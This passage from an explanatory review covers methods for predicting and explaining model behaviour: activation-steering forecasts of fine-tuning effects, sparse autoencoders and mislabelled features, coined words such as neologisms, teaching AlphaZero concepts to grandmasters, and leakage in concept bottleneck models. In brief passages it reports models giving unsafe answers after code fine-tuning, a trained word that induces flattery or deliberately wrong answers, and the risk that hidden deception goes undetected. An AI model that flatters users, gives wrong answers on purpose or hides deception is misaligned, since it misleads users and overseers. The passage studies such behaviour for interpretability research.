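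All four signals are easy to state in ordinary language. The direct forecasters had the same trait words, 100 examples from the dataset and the model's existing rate of misbehaviour, but most did little better than guessing. Chen and colleagues used earlier results to calculate R, choose the signals and set their weights. Human-chosen features can therefore help predict the effects of training when researchers use past results to decide which ones to keep, much as Goodman judged predicates by their record in past predictions. The choice of summary also matters, because a language model that Chen and colleagues trained directly on past outcomes reached only 0.682.

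Three of the four signals are the same for every model, so the method mostly rates datasets and explains little about why one model would react differently from another. The researchers tested it only on supervised fine-tuning with 1,000 examples. Multiple-choice answers may also be poor predictors of how a model behaves in long conversations. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a dataset, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether they behaved better in open-ended conversations.

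### Forecasts from a model's own activations

Wang and colleagues' method doesn't need a description of the data at all. They run the original model on the training examples, record its activations at the end of each one, and average them at every layer. They then ask the original model test questions and add a multiple of this average to its activations:

altered activations = ordinary activations + α × average activations for the dataset

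If the altered model names pandas as its favourite animal more often, the prediction is that fine-tuning on the dataset will have the same effect. On Qwen3-14B, the method took about a fifth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning. The table shows how often the model gave each answer when asked for its favourite animal, place or leader.

| Target of the dataset | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
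|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method got the direction right in three cases, all of which the keyword search and GPT-4o had missed. It greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan and was completely wrong about New York. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also nearly eliminated the model's preference for New York, so a general effect of training may have outweighed any effect specific to the dataset.

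Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, so these figures overstate how well the method would forecast the effects of a new dataset, where α has to be chosen without knowing the outcome. With four examples from the Reagan dataset, the prediction was 15.6 per cent when α was 1 and 17.6 per cent when it was 2. It fell to 0 when α was 3, because large values make the model produce nonsense.

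Wang and colleagues also tested the method on datasets of secure and insecure code. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75 per cent of a set of hostile prompts. This rose to 45.40 per cent after training on insecure code and to 47.85 per cent after training on secure code, the reverse of the order the dataset names suggest. The method predicted 44.85 per cent for insecure code and 45.05 per cent for secure code. That order is correct, but the difference is too small to rely on.

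The method requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Someone also has to choose the test questions. Averaging the activations can reveal a preference for pandas that no reader could find in the data, but only if the forecaster thinks to ask the model about its favourite animal.

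## What to do when human-chosen features fail

When an explanation fails on new cases, the analyst first needs to find out why, because the repair depends on the cause. If the features are missing information, the analyst needs new ones. If the rule has the wrong form, the analyst can keep the features and fit a better rule, as Ezaki and colleagues did for their agents on a circle.

A misleading name is harder to notice. If a probe called "truth" actually detects whether an answer follows instructions, its scores are still usable, but anyone who relies on the name will make wrong predictions from them.

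It makes sense to try a more flexible rule first, since that takes little effort. If that doesn't help, the analyst can learn features from the model, coin words for its concepts, teach people those concepts, or replace the model with one that has to use human concepts. Someone who only needs a forecast can also skip the explanation and predict from how similar models behaved.

### Learning features from the activations

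A sparse autoencoder finds features before anyone has named them. Researchers run a language model on a large body of text and record its activations h at one layer. They then train a small network with two parts. The encoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and the decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h. Each position in z is a learned feature, and the decoder stores a direction in the activations for each one. Training minimises the average of

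‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the active features, multiplied by a constant λ, and it discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and for some word they are (4, 3). Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce them exactly with sizes 4 and 3, for a penalty of 7λ. One feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) reproduces them exactly with size 5, for a penalty of 5λ. If this combination comes up often, training will tend to produce a feature for it. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature sizes z and lengthening the directions. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest features for each input,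 often with k between 32 and 150.

An autoencoder for one layer can have tens of thousands or even millions of features, too many for people to examine. A language model therefore usually reads passages in which a feature is highly active and writes a short description of the feature, such as "mentions of coffee". To score the description, a language model uses it to predict how active the feature will be in other passages, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values. These descriptions cover only what makes a feature active. *From Input to Output* (2026) proposes also describing the feature's effect on the output of the model being studied.

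This method can supply missing information, because it may find a feature that nobody would have listed. But the features are still named with ordinary human phrases, which can mislead.

### Whether learned features predict better

If a model generalises on the features an autoencoder finds, probes built from those features should work well on unfamiliar cases. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they picked the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a simple classifier to them. They compared these classifiers with standard methods applied directly to the model's activations, including logistic regression.

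Adding the autoencoder probes to the standard methods gave no meaningful improvement on average, whether data were plentiful, scarce or unbalanced. The autoencoder probes also did no better than logistic regression when the labels contained random errors. In eight tasks with test cases that differed from the training data, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, logistic regression often generalised better than the autoencoder probes.

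In one of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", a single learned feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. The feature is not active on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", fitted every English case, just as "green" fits every emerald examined before t.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract concept, whether a model can answer a question from what it has been told and what it knows. They picked features using questions about short passages. On these, the best feature was right about 80 per cent of the time and an ordinary linear probe about 90 per cent. They then tested both methods on other kinds of question, such as equations with an undefined variable and questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people. Both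 transferred unevenly. The linear probe did badly on the celebrity questions, while a few of the learned features did fairly well.

The autoencoder contained good features for several of the new question types, but they weren't the ones that had performed best on the original passages. Combining several features improved accuracy on those passages but didn't beat the best single feature on the new question types. So the autoencoder had learned more useful features than the results suggest, and the difficulty was in choosing the right ones.

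Learned features were more useful for finding clues that nobody had thought of. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one of the best features for telling ChatGPT's texts from human ones responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, another feature repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and the sentences where it did so often turned out to be ungrammatical. Judged by a majority vote of three language models, 25 per cent of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this one feature matched the corrected labels considerably more often than logistic regression did.

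Logistic regression could also have led the researchers to both discoveries, though a list of described features is easier to read than a set of weights. Barez and colleagues see autoencoders as tools for exploring what features exist, and recommend ordinary probes when the concept is already known. When an explanation fails, an autoencoder may therefore be most useful for suggesting which properties of the inputs to vary. Editing the inputs can then show whether the model responds to those properties.

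### Labels that don't fit their features

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined features from public autoencoders for Llama 3.1. Some worked as described. For example, a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

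A feature from a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model stopped writing "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral and used words such as "casket" instead. The feature seems to respond to the letters "coff", whatever the word means. Another feature, labelled as referring to hazards and influential experiences, was active on a camera's exposure setting. The researchers found many mismatches, but they chose their examples by hand, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is.

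*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) makes the point that even a correct description may fit many features, and so may not identify any one of them. The two coffee features are an example, since a person given only their labels would expect them to behave alike.

A label can also miss exceptions that training builds into a feature. Suppose one feature is active on words that start with S and another on the word "short", so that representing "short" takes two active features. Training can reduce this to one by building the direction for "starts with S" into the feature for "short". The general feature then stays inactive on that word, which researchers call absorption. It now follows the predicate "starts with S and isn't 'short'", a patchwork much like grue. But the passages that activate it most contain only words that start with S, so a label based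 on them can miss the exception.

*DECODE* (2026) points out that checking features one at a time misses absorption, because each feature looks clean by itself. Barez and colleagues describe a way to find it by fitting an ordinary probe for the same concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds strongly but the feature doesn't.

### The autoencoder as a surrogate

A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations, so it is itself a surrogate whose fidelity needs testing. Researchers often report how much of the variance in the activations it reproduces. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this measure on data they constructed from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance.

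Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had restricted the feature directions or activity patterns to random values. They made this comparison on real activations, where nobody knows the true features.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
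| Editing the model through its features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoders did almost as well on these tests, so good scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses. Retraining gives another reason for doubt. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features reappear when researchers train an autoencoder again on the same data from different random starting weights.

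A stricter test is to put the reconstructed activations back into the model and check whether its outputs stay the same. The analyst should include out-of-distribution inputs, because Friedman and colleagues found that simplified versions of networks trained on bracket sequences matched the originals on familiar structures but often failed on new ones. Even if the outputs match on these inputs, the autoencoder could be reproducing them through a different computation. Barez and colleagues warn that finding no sign of deception in such a surrogate doesn't show that the model is free of it.

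Some of these problems may be fixable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that unusually large activations can dominate the reconstruction error, so an autoencoder can score well by copying them while reconstructing the rest badly. Letting the dominant component bypass the autoencoder improved the reconstruction of everything else in the affected models, and made the highest-ranked features more reproducible across training runs. But a feature that reappears in every run may still be too narrow, for example by responding to "living room" only in English.

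### Coining new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should stop using familiar words for unfamiliar concepts. For example, researchers found a neuron whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name encourages people to assume that the neuron will match human judgements of sentiment on every text. A new label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", would remind them that the neuron's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out.

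The paper also argues that words are most useful at an intermediate level of detail. A full account of a network's calculations is too long to use, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too vague to support many predictions. A successful word applies in many situations, is still informative, and can be combined with other words.

To create such a word, the researchers add it to a language model's vocabulary. The model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, called its embedding, before processing it. The new word's embedding starts as random numbers or a copy of another word's embedding. The researchers write requests that contain the word and pair each with two responses, one that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't. Gradient descent adjusts the embedding until the model favours the first kind of response. Every other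 weight stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

In one demonstration, a new word replaced "ensure" in instructions about the length of a response. Google's Gemma model never met the length limits on the test questions with instructions in ordinary English, but met them much more often with the new word. In another, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It guessed 5 and 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right number, whereas ten random guesses would have a 69 per cent chance. A new word for "different from earlier responses" made its guesses far more varied.

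Both of these words convey human concepts to a model, which helps with control more than with explanation. A third word conveys a concept from the model to humans. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, but refused when they asked for one that was extremely not "good". Refusals were indeed among the answers that Gemma tended to score lowest.

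Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that people can describe any concept by combining words they already have. They accept that a long description may always be possible, but compare this to having no word for "house" and describing one every time it comes up. People would also have no easy way to form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument about communication, but prediction doesn't require a short description. A clumsy paragraph that correctly states which messages a chatbot refuses is a successful explanation. A short word can also hide the difficulty, as Scorzato's "Ξ-people" did, because it helps only those who can tell when it applies.

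Others object that researchers should instead map a network's circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out particular steps, in enough detail to explain everything it does. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this becomes impractical as models grow, and that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without really understanding how it works. They also reject the hope that larger models will share all human concepts, because a model that surpasses people is likely to have concepts that people lack.

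### Asking a model what a new word means

If people can't tell what a new word means, they can try asking the model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven concepts on Gemma-3-4B. They asked the model a dozen questions about each word and had a stronger model condense the replies into a description. To test a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how far the model's behaviour moved from its usual level (0 per cent) towards that of the training examples (100 per cent). They also tested single-word synonyms the model had suggested.

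| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the descriptions worked well, even though the model had seen only examples of the behaviour, not descriptions of it. But a description can pass this test and still mislead people. The one for wrong answers was an instruction to give unhelpful replies, such as a random word or a string of characters. Such replies are wrong, but a person who read this description would not expect an ordinary but false sentence.

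Some synonyms affected models in ways that an English speaker would not have predicted from their meanings. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, fell from 37 to 4.

New words can also capture concepts that people would struggle to define. Hewitt and colleagues trained one for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. With this word in the prompt, 67 per cent of Gemma's answers met the condition, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. Later work mostly uses new words to control models' behaviour. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains them on definitions, while *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*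 (Africa and Holmes, 2026) uses them to keep users from triggering unwanted behaviour. The latter method worked for some traits but not for sycophancy or harassment.

Coining a new word can fix a misleading name, but it requires access to the model's weights and a set of contrasting examples. Those examples bring back the problem of aliasing. If they contrast flattering answers with other answers, the flattering ones may also be longer, so the new word could capture length instead of flattery.

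### Teaching people the model's concepts

People learn many concepts from examples, without a definition. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind used examples to teach chess grandmasters concepts that AlphaZero had learned and human players apparently hadn't.

AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the activations z⁺ along its preferred continuation with the activations z⁻ along a worse one, and looked for a direction v that satisfied

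v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

From the directions that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, so that it would depend on few activations. This direction represents something that the better plan has more of throughout, such as active pieces. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They checked the method by applying a version of it to concepts that people had already labelled. In the layer they later used, the condition held in 76 to 100 per cent of held-out comparisons, depending on the set of concepts.

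The researchers then discarded concepts that were hard to teach. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20 per cent of the time, and trained it on positions that illustrated a single concept. Learning a teachable concept should improve this student's play on other positions of the same kind, and by more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games would. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

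To test whether the remaining concepts were new to people, the researchers tried to reconstruct each concept's direction twice, once from activations recorded on human games and once from activations recorded on AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match, which removed 27.1 per cent of those left.

The four grandmasters, who had all won world championship titles, first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and took another test. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would capture on the kingside with a rook, while AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 to begin regrouping on the other side of the board. The players' comments also suggested that they understood the plans behind such moves.

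This is a direct test of prediction, because the players had to name the moves that AlphaZero would make. But four players is a very small sample, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's general style. The student networks that learned one concept also improved on random positions, though by less. Because the filter was strict, the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

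Teaching supplies missing information by giving people a feature they didn't have before. It takes a lot of expertise, since the learners here were among the best chess players in the world, and chess makes it unusually easy to check what they have learned. An auditor who studies hundreds of a chatbot's refusals may develop a similar intuition about them, but would need to test it on new messages to find out whether it predicts what the chatbot will refuse.

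### Making the model use human concepts

Developers can also change the model to suit the explanation. A concept bottleneck model first scores each input on a list of human concepts, then computes its output from those scores. A classifier for huskies and wolves might score ears, muzzle and tail, then choose a label from their weighted sum. If the bottleneck works, only these concepts can affect the label, so an explanation that uses them isn't missing any information. People can also read the rule that connects the concepts to the label instead of guessing its form.

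A concept's score can carry more information than the concept's name suggests, which researchers call leakage. For example, huskies and wolves both have pointed ears, so knowing that an animal has them doesn't help to tell the two apart. But a network might score "pointed ears" at 0.99 for a husky on grass and 0.91 for a wolf in snow. A person would read both scores as "yes", while the final step could use the difference to detect the snow.

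*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures this for a concept i as

leakage = max(0, [I(cᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ*, y)] ÷ H(y))

y is the correct label, cᵢ is the model's score and cᵢ* is the true value of the concept. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is how much knowing the score or the true value reduces that uncertainty. If half the animals are wolves, H(y) is 1 bit. The true value removes none of this uncertainty, because all the animals have pointed ears. If every wolf stands in snow and scores 0.91, and every husky scores 0.99, the score removes all of the uncertainty, so the leakage is 1.

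*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports this measure for four designs, based on one training run each.

| Design | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 |
| Concept embeddings (several numbers per concept) | 0.098 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 |

The energy-based design looks best on leakage only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Concept scores don't have to carry extra information when the model can bypass them, so low leakage doesn't guarantee that an explanation in those concepts is correct.

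Leakage also shows up in a model's accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares that accuracy with the best that any predictor could achieve from the true concepts, and counts the excess as leakage. Correcting a leaky model's concept scores by hand can make its predicted labels less accurate, because the correct values lack the extra information the model relied on.

Another test scrambles the concepts during training so that their names no longer match their content. A model that depends on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test on a design that gets its concept labels from another AI model instead of people, and found strong leakage through the continuous scores. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

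*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a simple remedy, which is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the final step. The scores 0.99 and 0.91 both become 1, so the information about snow disappears. However, the model can then be only as accurate as the listed concepts allow, and somebody has to choose and label those concepts before training.

Rounding a score doesn't ensure that it measures the concept it is named after. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) recounts earlier research showing that a network can predict a concept accurately while relying on features unrelated to it. For example, a network could score "bushy tail" by detecting snow if the two appeared together in its training pictures. The final rule would then mislead people even though they could read it.
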